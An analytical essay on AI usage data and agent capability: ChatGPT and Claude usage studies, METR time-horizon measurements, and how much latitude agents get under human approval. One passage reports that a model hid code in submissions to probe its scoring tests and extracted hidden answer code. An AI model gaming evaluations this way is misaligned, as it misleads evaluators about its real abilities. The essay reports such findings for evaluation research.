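Claude's users program an unusual amount. ChatGPT has far more users, and they are more typical. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) studied about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. The researchers, several of whom worked at OpenAI, had a language model classify one message from each conversation, so none of them read what users had written. The sample covers adults on consumer plans and excludes company accounts.

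Practical guidance, seeking information, and writing accounted for nearly 80% of ChatGPT use. Programming made up 4.2% of messages, whereas an earlier study of Claude found that it made up 33% of work-related conversations. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary of the study, reports that practical guidance made up 29% of messages and that writing fell from 36% to 24%.

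Chatterji and colleagues' topics are very broad, so comparing the 80% with Anthropic's 24% doesn't show that people use ChatGPT more narrowly. "Writing" includes composing an email, translating a contract and criticizing a short story, which O*NET would place in several occupations.

In their data on work, getting information was among the five most common activities in nearly every occupation, from management to sales, and so was making decisions and solving problems. About two-thirds of the writing messages asked ChatGPT to change text that the user supplied rather than to produce something new. ChatGPT is thus used across many occupations, but for similar things in each, and many of those uses are brief help with a task that the person still does.

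Chatterji and colleagues also divide messages by what the user wants. About 49% were "asking", for information or advice, 40% were "doing", where the user wants a finished output, and 11% were "expressing", where the user wants neither. "Doing" made up 56% of work messages. But the category includes requests such as tidying up a paragraph, so much of it is not agentic.

Personal use of ChatGPT has grown faster than work use. Between June 2024 and June 2025, work messages more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day, but other messages grew eightfold, and their share rose from 53% to 73%. Most of this shift came from existing users changing their habits, not from new kinds of users. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the share of work messages kept falling through December 2025, and OpenAI (2026) reports that the decline continued in the first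 quarter of 2026.

OpenAI's later publications give more weight to action. *From asking to doing* (August 2026) reported that people were more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as outside it. This compares two settings, so it doesn't show the shift over time that the title implies. The same three topics were still the most common. The fastest-growing use was making, analysing and finding images and other media, which made up 7.8% of messages.

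OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that within six months of signing up, users had doubled the number of different tasks they had ever tried, out of 53 categories. That number can never fall, because a task tried once stays in the count. A user who asked for one recipe and one poem and then went back to editing emails would look as if they had permanently broadened their use.

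Long agent runs are mostly absent from these figures. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which extends the series to September 2026, excludes company accounts and the Codex coding agent. OpenAI acknowledges that the data probably underrepresent business and technical use. Although the ChatGPT data are good evidence of how the public uses a general assistant, they are weak evidence on whether general agents have arrived.

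### Automation without latitude

Anthropic also classifies exchanges as automation or augmentation, based on how the user and Claude work together. Automation covers "directive" exchanges, in which the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth, and "feedback loops", in which the user automates a task and gives Claude feedback as needed. In augmentation, the user asks for an explanation, revises work with Claude, or asks for comments on their own work.

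In September 2025 Anthropic classified 77% of business use of its API as automation, compared with about 50% of use on Claude.ai. Automation here means only that a person takes little part in the exchange, so the figures don't measure how much businesses left for the AI to decide.

Anthropic's example is a request to translate a paragraph into French. It is highly automated, since the user sends it once and takes the result, but it involves little autonomy, because the original text largely determines the answer. The insurer's request to extract details from a claim form is more extreme, because no person takes part and the model can't look at another document, question the claim or choose what happens next.

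Conversely, Anthropic counts someone who designs a website with Claude over twenty messages as augmenting their work, even if Claude chooses the layout, the code and most of the wording.

Anthropic measured autonomy separately from automation in November 2025 by having Claude rate, from 1 to 5, how much of the decision-making users left to it. API use scored lower than Claude.ai use at every level of task complexity, even though about three-quarters of API use counted as automation, compared with less than half of Claude.ai use.

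That result calls for some caution because API requests arrive without any link to earlier ones, so Anthropic can only examine a single request and its reply. If a coding agent decides over two hundred steps to abandon one design and try another, the records may show two hundred small instructions, each with little room for judgement. The method suits pipelines like the insurer's, but it could miss most of the judgement an agent exercises over a long run.

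Delegation has also not grown steadily. On Claude.ai, automation rose from 41% of conversations in January 2025 to about 49% that August, then fell to 45% in November. Between August and November, Anthropic switched to a newer version of Claude to classify the conversations, which may account for a little of the fall. Augmentation gained slightly again in February 2026.

Anthropic reported that automation in its API traffic fell sharply between November and February, while augmentation rose only slightly, which suggests that the share of exchanges fitting neither category grew. Claude Code's many small calls might explain this, because a fragment from the middle of a programming session is hard to label as either. If so, the fall shows that the categories work less well on agents, and is not evidence that businesses are taking work back from AI.

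The evidence on experience is clearer. People who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier gave it fewer directive tasks than newer users did, and more often revised work with it. Anthropic had suggested a year before that experienced users might automate more, and it acknowledged that the data showed the opposite pattern. The difference may come from who these users are rather than from their experience, since early customers were more technical and people who gave up on Claude aren't in the sample. Still, the finding counts somewhat against the expectation that people delegate more as they get used to AI, at least in chat.

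### Small specialised models

Models themselves could also become specialized again. Belcak and colleagues argued in 2025 that small language models suit much of the work inside agents, because an agent often repeats the same few kinds of request. A model that only has to turn a sentence into a correctly formatted database query doesn't need knowledge of poetry or medicine. A developer can fine-tune a small model for that job, which may make each call much cheaper, and keep a general model for the requests that need it.

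Whether a small model saves money depends on volume. Let *F* be the cost of building and testing the small model, *g* the price of a call to the general model, and *s* the price of a call to the small one. The small model pays for itself after *F* / (*g* − *s*) calls. Suppose it costs $20,000 to build, and a call costs 1 cent with the general model and a tenth of a cent with the small one. Recovering the $20,000 then takes about 2.2 million calls. If the insurer handles 1,000 claims a day and makes two calls for each, it would need about three years. A company making 100,000 calls a day would need about three weeks.

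If general models get cheaper, a small model takes longer to break even. If their price falls from one cent to half a cent, the insurer needs almost seven years, and its claim form will probably have changed by then. Small models are therefore most attractive for frequent tasks that stay the same, which are also the tasks closest to Drexler's original services.

The available evidence on whether firms have made this switch is indirect. In September 2025, Anthropic found that its API customers were only weakly sensitive to price. The model's capabilities and the value of the automated task seemed to matter more to them than the cost of a call. This is a poor sign for small models, whose main advantage is price, but the customers who care most about price may never have chosen Anthropic.

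The March 2026 edition shows customers matching the model to the task. Anthropic sells three classes of model, with Opus the most capable and expensive. For every extra $10 in the hourly wage of the people who normally do a task, Opus's share of use rose by 1.5 percentage points on Claude.ai and by 2.8 points in the API. The larger increase in the API makes sense because businesses that run the same process many times have more to gain from choosing carefully. But even Anthropic's cheaper models are general-purpose, so sending easy work to them saves money without bringing back separate systems for separate tasks.

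Wider use of small models would not restore the picture that foundation models overturned, either. Developers often train a small model on examples produced by a large one, a method known as distillation, so the specialist gets its skill from a generalist and may also inherit its mistakes. This resembles Drexler's idea of a service that builds other services. Anthropic's records don't show how many firms have gone this far, because a company that moves a task to its own small model takes that traffic out of the sample.

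## How long a task models can finish

Usage records show which jobs people give a model, but not how long a job it could finish on its own. The best-known attempt to measure this is by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that tests frontier models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs AI agents on the same tasks, and calculates how the agents' success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

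METR introduced task length as a measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because it had observed that agents often had the skill and knowledge for each step but struggled to string many steps together. A test of task length therefore comes closer to measuring agency than an exam of separate questions does.

### METR's method

The tasks come from two existing collections, HCAST and RE-Bench, and a set of shorter new tasks. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives the examples of training a classifier, which takes a person about 45 minutes, and training a robust image model, which takes about four hours.

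To find a task's length, METR hires professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and times them. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. The length is usually the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took when checking that the task worked.

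METR then picks a harness for the model, adjusts it on a small practice set, and runs the model six times on each task in a larger test set. A program can score the results, and reviewers look at suspicious runs for cheating. The last step, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes it, is to fit a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of task length. The logarithm makes the step from one minute to two count as much as the step from one hour to two. The curve has the form

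*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *k* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

### One model's curve

Claude Opus 4.5, for example, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original set of tasks, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the measure's researchers, rounds the longer figure to 4 hours 50 minutes. Newer models have since passed both figures.

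These two points determine the curve. At the 80% point the formula requires (27/289)^*k* = 1/4, with both times in minutes, so *k* = ln 4 / ln(289/27), or about 0.58. The curve is quite flat, predicting success on about 96% of one-minute tasks and about 43% of eight-hour tasks.

GPT-5, from three months earlier, had a steeper curve. The forum user tdo (2025) relayed METR's figures for it in *tdko's Shortform*, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. From GPT-5 to the later model, the 50% horizon more than doubled but the 80% horizon grew by two minutes, so someone who needed an agent to be right four times out of five would have noticed almost no progress.

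The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler model in 2025, in which an agent runs the same risk of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need. The chance of success then halves each time the task length *t* grows by the 50% horizon *h*, so *p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*), and the 80% horizon is always about 32% of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon would be about 93 minutes, over three times the 27 minutes that METR found.

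The gap suggests that tasks of the same length differ a great deal in how hard they are for a model. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every minute of every task carried the same risk of failure, tasks of similar length would have had similar success rates. A model that always passed half the tasks and always failed the other half, whatever their length, would have a completely flat curve. A fairly flat curve therefore means that length explains only part of why the model fails, and that much depends on what the task is.

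The shape of the curve matters a lot to a business. *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a page on the newsletter of the AI critic Gary Marcus, puts the reliability needed for unsupervised commercial use between 95% and 99.9%, depending on the field. It describes 50% as already very useful in research, where a person can keep the good results and throw away the rest. At 95%, Ord's model would give Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 21 minutes, and the fitted curve would give it about two minutes. Neither number is very reliable, because both are far from the measured points. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could change the result.

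### The trend since 2023

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates for a series of leading models as of April 2026. The last row of the table comes from a METR test reported by The Decoder.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, behind the first ChatGPT | November 2022 | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
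| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | At least 16 hours |

From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, doubling about every 4.7 months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of faster growth since 2024.

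The estimated growth rate depends on the starting year. In January 2026 METR (2026) released a revised set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and estimated that the length of task models can finish had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. That is roughly sevenfold and seventeenfold growth per year. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post about the same release, estimated tenfold growth per year, up from threefold before 2024. Its author expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were already spending a large share of their computing budget on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

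METR's revisions have changed its horizon estimates for the same models. For Time Horizon 1.1, it added longer tasks, removed flawed ones, and re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Most of the new values fell within the old margins of error. In March 2026, it corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. After both revisions, GPT-5's estimated horizon had risen from 2 hours 17 minutes to about three hours.

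The growth rate is less sensitive to errors in the human times than the individual horizons are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis treating those times as uncertain, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons changed much more. For instance, METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed, and accounting for those failures raised the horizons by 28–47%. This difference is expected because an error that makes every task look half as long halves every horizon but leaves the growth rate unchanged. An error that is proportionally larger for longer tasks would change the growth rate. METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which would make the long tasks longer than METR estimated, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test for this.

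A doubling of the time horizon may also represent more progress at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs, and recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models. Between two minutes and 30 minutes, tasks hardly became harder for the models. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. The horizons of GPT-4 and o1 lie near the two ends of this easier range, so the 2023–2024 part of the trend probably overstates the models' progress. The growth since then is harder to attribute to this effect.

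### Beyond 16 hours

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the model fails. By 2026 it was running out of them. Only five of its 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long, and METR now warns that estimates above that length are unreliable. Estimates were already imprecise for Opus 4.6, which had a central estimate of 12 hours and a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee reports that David Rein of METR urged people to take the noise in this estimate seriously.

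When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than by any public model it had tested with the same standard harness (METR, 2026). In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting such runs as failures lowers the estimated time horizon and counting them as successes raises it, so the estimates ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270. METR considered none of them reliable, but still judged that the model was not far above the best existing ones.

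Five long tasks at six runs each give only 30 results at the top of the range, so a few decisions can have a large effect.

Some forecasters have extended the trend past this limit by using other measures of capability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The estimate comes from a statistical relation between time horizons and an index of general test scores. It is much weaker evidence than the earlier points on the chart because it assumes that the relation holds at lengths where METR had almost no tasks to check it.

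METR has since moved towards fewer, harder tests and longer tasks. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including one on speeding up the training of a small language model and one on judging conceptual arguments. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR added tasks that were far longer or more open-ended than the old ones, and that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

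### Horizons outside software

Long task horizons would be strong evidence for general agents if they held across most kinds of work. METR's main figures can't show that, because nearly all the tasks behind them involve computing.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other fields, including self-driving and operating a computer. Few benchmarks include a human time for every task, so METR used a method that works with coarser data, and it warned that many of these data were less robust than its own. It found similar exponential growth in these fields but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

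Such gaps can close fairly quickly if the growth continues. A field whose horizon is a hundredth of software's is between six and seven doublings behind. It would reach software's present level in just under four years if its horizon doubled every seven months, or in a little over two years if it doubled every four. The comparison is therefore evidence against the idea that models will remain able to finish long tasks only in programming. But it covers only fields where someone had already found a way to score results, so it isn't evidence of what happens in the rest.

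Progress may be slower in parts of the economy where a program can't check the work. Reid and colleagues attribute much of the recent improvement in agents to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each attempt and training reinforces the ones that pass. Because software tasks like METR's can be scored automatically, companies can also train models on similar tasks. Long-term planning has no such check, because nobody can look up whether a plan was the best one, and an early error affects every later step. METR's original tasks therefore come from the part of the economy where this training works best.

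The November update offers a more direct test because it included work that depends on judgement. In one task, models designed new evaluations for AI, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Two tasks close to AI research can't represent law or management, but the results fit the task-automation description's prediction that long jobs succeed mainly where people can check them.

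### Clean tasks and messy ones

Even within software, METR's tasks differ from most paid work. Each has clear instructions, everything needed to finish it, and a definite test of success. Lee points out that workplace tasks are often tied to other tasks and people, that the goal may change halfway, and that colleagues may disagree about whether someone did the job well.

METR's original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* stresses that no model in that study scored above 30% on the messier half, though this figure is out of date because the models were from early 2025. METR later found that agents' performance also drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test, since code can pass every test and still be something a colleague would refuse to use.

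The human times also come from people who are skilled but new to the problem, and METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer. Somebody who knows the project well might need far less time. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do what an experienced employee does in a working day.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports figures on the company's own researchers' tasks, which are closer to real work. Agents completed 46% of tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. Success varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves a model to users. These are one company's estimates about its own staff and products.

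Fitting METR's curve to these figures gives a rough comparison. The calculation below uses 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two ranges.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| 50% horizon from the fitted curve | About 51 minutes | About 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon from the fitted curve | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

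The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the pace on METR's chart, but the 80% horizon hardly changed. A fit to two points is crude, and the 80% values are extrapolated far below two hours, the shortest task length in the data. Researchers may also have given the agents harder tasks as they improved, which would keep success rates down.

Naam reaches a similar estimate with a more careful method. He puts the 80% horizon at about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools. METR's 80% horizon for Mythos Preview was four hours. Naam projects METR's trend to newer models and finds that the benchmark overstates the length of real tasks models can finish 33-fold at OpenAI and 41-fold at Google. He concludes that the famous charts are badly misleading about both what AI can do now and how fast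 it is improving.

Naam's conclusion about the present level is weaker than it looks. He cites an estimate that an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster than the general programmers these benchmarks rely on. If so, unfamiliarity could account for a factor of ten out of the 33, leaving a factor of about three, or fewer than two doublings. His point about reliability is more serious. On METR's tasks, the 80% horizon rose from 25 minutes with GPT-5 to four hours with Mythos Preview in less than a year, but OpenAI's data show nothing comparable. Agents at OpenAI seem to finish more of the long tasks than before while still failing at many short ones, so anyone who can't predict which tasks they will fail has to keep checking their work.

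### What a long horizon shows about agency

The hours in a 16-hour horizon measure how difficult a task is for a person. METR explicitly rejects the common reading that a model with this horizon can work alone for 16 hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and have less to look up. How long agents run in practice is a separate measurement, and a slow agent might run all night on something a person could do in an hour.

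Repeating a short task many times also doesn't make it a long one. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each take one. The insurer's software could therefore process claim forms for years without its horizon increasing. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that only someone who knows what has already been tried can understand.

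This gives some support to Richard Ngo's claim that many tasks can't be cleanly divided among narrow services. At least in software, models now succeed at least half the time on indivisible jobs that take a skilled person most of a day. Designers don't have to split such a job into pieces first, as they would if models could do only a few minutes' work.

METR chose every goal in its test, supplied the tools and decided what counted as finished, so an agent that passes a 16-hour task still fits Drexler's idea of a service. The test doesn't measure whether a system can find out what needs doing, or whether anyone would let it decide. It also ends when the task is complete, while a general agent is supposed to keep making progress on a goal over long periods.

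METR has tried to measure that kind of continuing progress with what it calls the expenditure horizon. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, this is the budget, including the cost of computing, at which a person and an agent achieve the same amount of improvement. The agent usually achieves more on smaller budgets, and the person on larger ones.

METR's first trial used a public contest to see who can train a small language model fastest. The contest has no fixed end point, since training can always be made faster. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that people needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed, and that most of those hours went into ideas that failed. METR let each of six models spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved gains of about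 1% and 1.5%. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

The best agents in that trial contributed the equivalent of two to three working days by a skilled person. Above a budget of about $3,300, a person achieved more than any of the agents for the same money, though METR calls its figure for the human cost very uncertain. Stronger models have appeared since the trial.

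## How much agents are left to decide

METR's tests let an agent work until it finishes, but customers often give the same model much less latitude. Measuring how much latitude agents have in practice therefore requires observing them in use.

Anthropic describes an agent's autonomy in practice as "co-constructed" by the product, the user and the model. A programmer might ask an agent to rebuild an old program overnight. If the harness asks for approval before every edit, the agent will still be waiting to make its first change in the morning. If the programmer has switched approvals off but the model stops to ask which of two database designs to use, the work also halts until the programmer returns. The agent works until morning only if the product allows it, the user has chosen to allow it, and the model doesn't stop to ask.

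### Short turns and a long tail

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the most detailed public study of how much agents are left to decide. It uses data from Claude Code and Anthropic's API. Anthropic can follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish, but nearly all the work in them is software. The API serves thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't link their requests into sessions, so it sampled 998,481 single tool calls and had Claude judge each one from the surrounding instructions and conversation.

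Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes or has a question, or when the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Over several months, the median and nearly every other percentile below the 99th hardly changed.

The change came among the very longest turns. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. From mid-January it fell to about 42 minutes. Anthropic suggests two reasons for the fall: the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which changed the mix of sessions, and people returned from hobby projects over the holidays to more tightly defined work. If changes in who uses the product and why can lower the figure, they could also have contributed to the earlier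 rise.

Turn length is only a rough measure of how much an agent is left to decide. A model can finish the same job in a shorter turn if it is faster or splits the job among subagents. Waiting for slow tests makes a turn longer without giving the agent anything more to decide.

Approval settings are more direct evidence of how much users leave to the agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. The sample covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users liked the product enough to stay and may have been more trusting from the start, but even they used full auto-approval in fewer than half of their sessions.

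Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic also mentions that experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more help. The interruption rate doesn't show how closely experienced users watched the other 91% of turns, because a user who reads along and finds nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who isn't watching.

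People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much. Only 5% happened because users changed their minds about what they wanted.

Claude Code also limits its own latitude by stopping to ask for clarification. It did this more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of the cases where it stopped itself, it was offering the user a choice between approaches. Such choices are a large part of the latitude an agent can have in software work, and here Claude left them to the user. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, so a model trained to guess instead would have longer turns without being more capable. Anthropic adds that Claude may be stopping at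 the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions.

### What the tool calls show

In the API sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. This may be because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Individual actions therefore get the least human supervision on the tasks where agents have the most to decide.

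Anthropic regards its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. When its staff checked the labels, Claude was nearly always right when it had labeled an case as having no human involved, but it sometimes detected a person who wasn't there, for instance when an agent was moderating a message that a user had written. The estimates may also miss some human involvement, because a customer's employees may review the results later in a system that Anthropic can't see.

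Claude also rated each call from 1 to 10 for autonomy. The groups of similar calls with the highest averages included routine checks that a computer system was still running, at 8.0, and automatic meeting reminders, at 7.6. Like Feng and colleagues' agent with only a calculator, the agents doing these tasks run unsupervised but have hardly anything to decide. Autonomy in these ratings seems to mean independence from immediate instructions, which is only part of latitude.

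Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce followed, each with no more than a few percent. This is good evidence that the activity of agents built on Claude was concentrated in software engineering, but it overstates the share of agents that worked in that field. Anthropic acknowledges that sampling calls gives extra weight to long runs, such as those in which a coding agent repeatedly edits files. If each software deployment makes three times as many calls as any other deployment, half of the calls come from a quarter of the deployments. If each makes ten times as many, half of the calls come from about 9% of the deployments.

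Because of the same weighting, a much larger share of runs than 0.8% could include an irreversible action. A rate of 0.8% is one call in 125, so an agent that makes 124 reversible edits and then publishes the result fits it exactly, even though every run ends in an action that nobody can undo.

### The same work in two products

The June 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index comes closer to isolating the product's contribution. It sorts sessions into more than 30 kinds of output, such as an email, a translation or a website, and again has Claude rate its autonomy from 1 to 5. It then compares Claude Code with a combined group of the chat assistant and the office agent Cowork.

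Claude Code scored higher for 26 of 31 kinds of output, and by 0.37 points on average. About a third of the gap arose because people use it to make different things, including more that involve many choices. The other two-thirds came from people delegating more on the same tasks. Blog posts are the clearest case. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced one took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that did so contained a single human prompt.

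Anthropic infers that the product probably matters more than the model in explaining Claude Code's higher score. A better model might contribute, since Opus, Anthropic's most capable class at the time, served 54% of Claude Code sessions and 10% of the others. But Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher among sessions that used Sonnet, a cheaper class.

That inference goes a little too far, because the users differ as well. Someone who opens a coding agent to write a blog post is probably more technical than the average chat user and more used to delegating. The single prompt could also be a long one that fixes the outline, tone and length, in which case the user decided most of the post before the agent started. The comparison does establish that latitude varies with the setting while the class of model stays the same. The gap of 0.37 is less than a tenth of the scale's four-point range,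 but Cowork uses the methods of Claude Code, so grouping it with chat probably makes the gap smaller than it would be between an agent and a plain chat assistant.

Within chat and Cowork, the index also compared work tasks by the wages of the people who normally do them. In conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations, Claude produced 1.34 times as much per turn as in those about tasks from the worst-paid third, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. So people stayed involved in the more valuable work even as Claude did more of it. This favours the task-automation description, which predicts that people keep the important decisions, although chat is where one would most expect them to do so.

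### Six agent hours for every employee hour

Anthropic's staff probably let its agents decide as much as anyone does. *How Employment Is Changing at Anthropic* (October 2026) examined the staff using company records, calendars, surveys and 17 interviews. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* notes that two of the study's four authors are Anthropic economists, and that the authors doubt whether the rest of the economy could copy many of the company's practices.

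According to the report, by August the agents directed by individual employees were working about six times as many hours as the employees. In the research teams, according to Financial Express, the ratio was 19 to one. Yet the agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in these interactive sessions waiting for a person. The title of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, comes from an employee's description of what this is like.

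The two figures are compatible because agents' hours add up and a session's waiting time doesn't reduce the total. According to Diario TI's Spanish-language account, *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*, Anthropic assumes that each employee works 40 hours a week. For agents, it adds up the running time of every agent and subagent, excluding waits of more than 30 minutes. Ten subagents running in parallel for an hour therefore count as ten hours.

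Suppose that an employee's sessions stay open throughout the working week, that the agents' hours contain no waiting at all, and that *s* agents are at work, on average, in a session that is running. If *R* is the ratio of agent hours to human hours and *w* is the share of session time spent waiting, the number of sessions the employee needs to have open is

*N* = *R* / (*s*(1 − *w*))

With a ratio of six and 80% waiting, *N* is 30/*s*. An employee whose agents never use subagents would need 30 sessions open at once, which sounds like too many for most people. With five agents at work in each running session, six open sessions would be enough.

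The amount of supervision this implies depends heavily on *s*. In the table below, each session runs for ten minutes and then waits for 40 minutes, and the employee spends the whole week going from one waiting session to the next. The ten-minute run time is invented, but both columns reproduce the two published figures.

| | No subagents | Five agents per running session |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions open at once | 30 | 6 |
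| Agent hours per 40-hour week | 240 | 240 |
| Share of session time spent waiting | 80% | 80% |
| Most attention the employee can give each stop | 1 minute 40 seconds | 8 minutes 20 seconds |

An employee with less than two minutes for each stop can do little more than glance at the result and approve it, while one with eight minutes can read a fair amount and change the plan. The published figures don't distinguish between these situations, so the six-to-one ratio is much weaker evidence of how much the agents were left to decide than it first seems. It also doesn't mean that the agents did six times as much useful work. If the count includes waits shorter than half an hour, part of the six hours is waiting.

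An agent waits when it needs a decision, but also when it has finished and its user is in a meeting, so the 80% isn't the share of decisions that people make. It also excludes agents that run with no employee in the session, which probably have the most latitude. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* quotes the report as saying that these autonomous agents and the interactive ones together first exceeded human hours in March. The August ratio counts only interactive agents, so the two figures don't show a trend.

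Still, the waiting bears on the old argument between Gwern, Ngo and Drexler over whether companies will keep people in the process. By Gwern's rule about bottlenecks, an infinitely fast model would shorten a session that is 80% waiting by only a fifth, while removing the waits would make it five times as fast. The pressure to remove the person is weaker than this speedup suggests, because a waiting session matters little if its user is busy with another one. The company runs short of users' attention, and it can get more agent work from the same attention only by letting agents do more between stops or by spending less time on each stop, both of which usually leave more to the agent.

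Employees at Anthropic seem to have moved in that direction, partly from necessity. The report estimates that reading all the output of their interactive sessions would take engineering and research employees 424 hours a week, more than ten times a normal working week. It would take 43 hours in finance and accounting and 35 in sales. Engineers can run tests instead of reading every line, and much of the output may not be worth reading. But employees who don't have time to read what they approve are leaving more decisions to the agent than their approval settings suggest.

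They have also shifted some of their effort to what the report calls meta-work, such as writing standing instructions for agents, coordinating several of them and building systems to track what they do. Meta-work's share of interactive sessions rose from 10% in the autumn of 2025 to 22% the following spring. People doing this work decide less about individual actions and more about the rules for agents, a change that neither description of AI clearly predicts. An employee who writes the rules for twenty agents still sets their limits, as Drexler expected, but may know very little of what any of them did that day.

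### The deployment overhang

The February study also makes the broader claim that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang." If this is right, the short turns and frequent approvals reflect habit and caution, and agents could become much more independent without better models.

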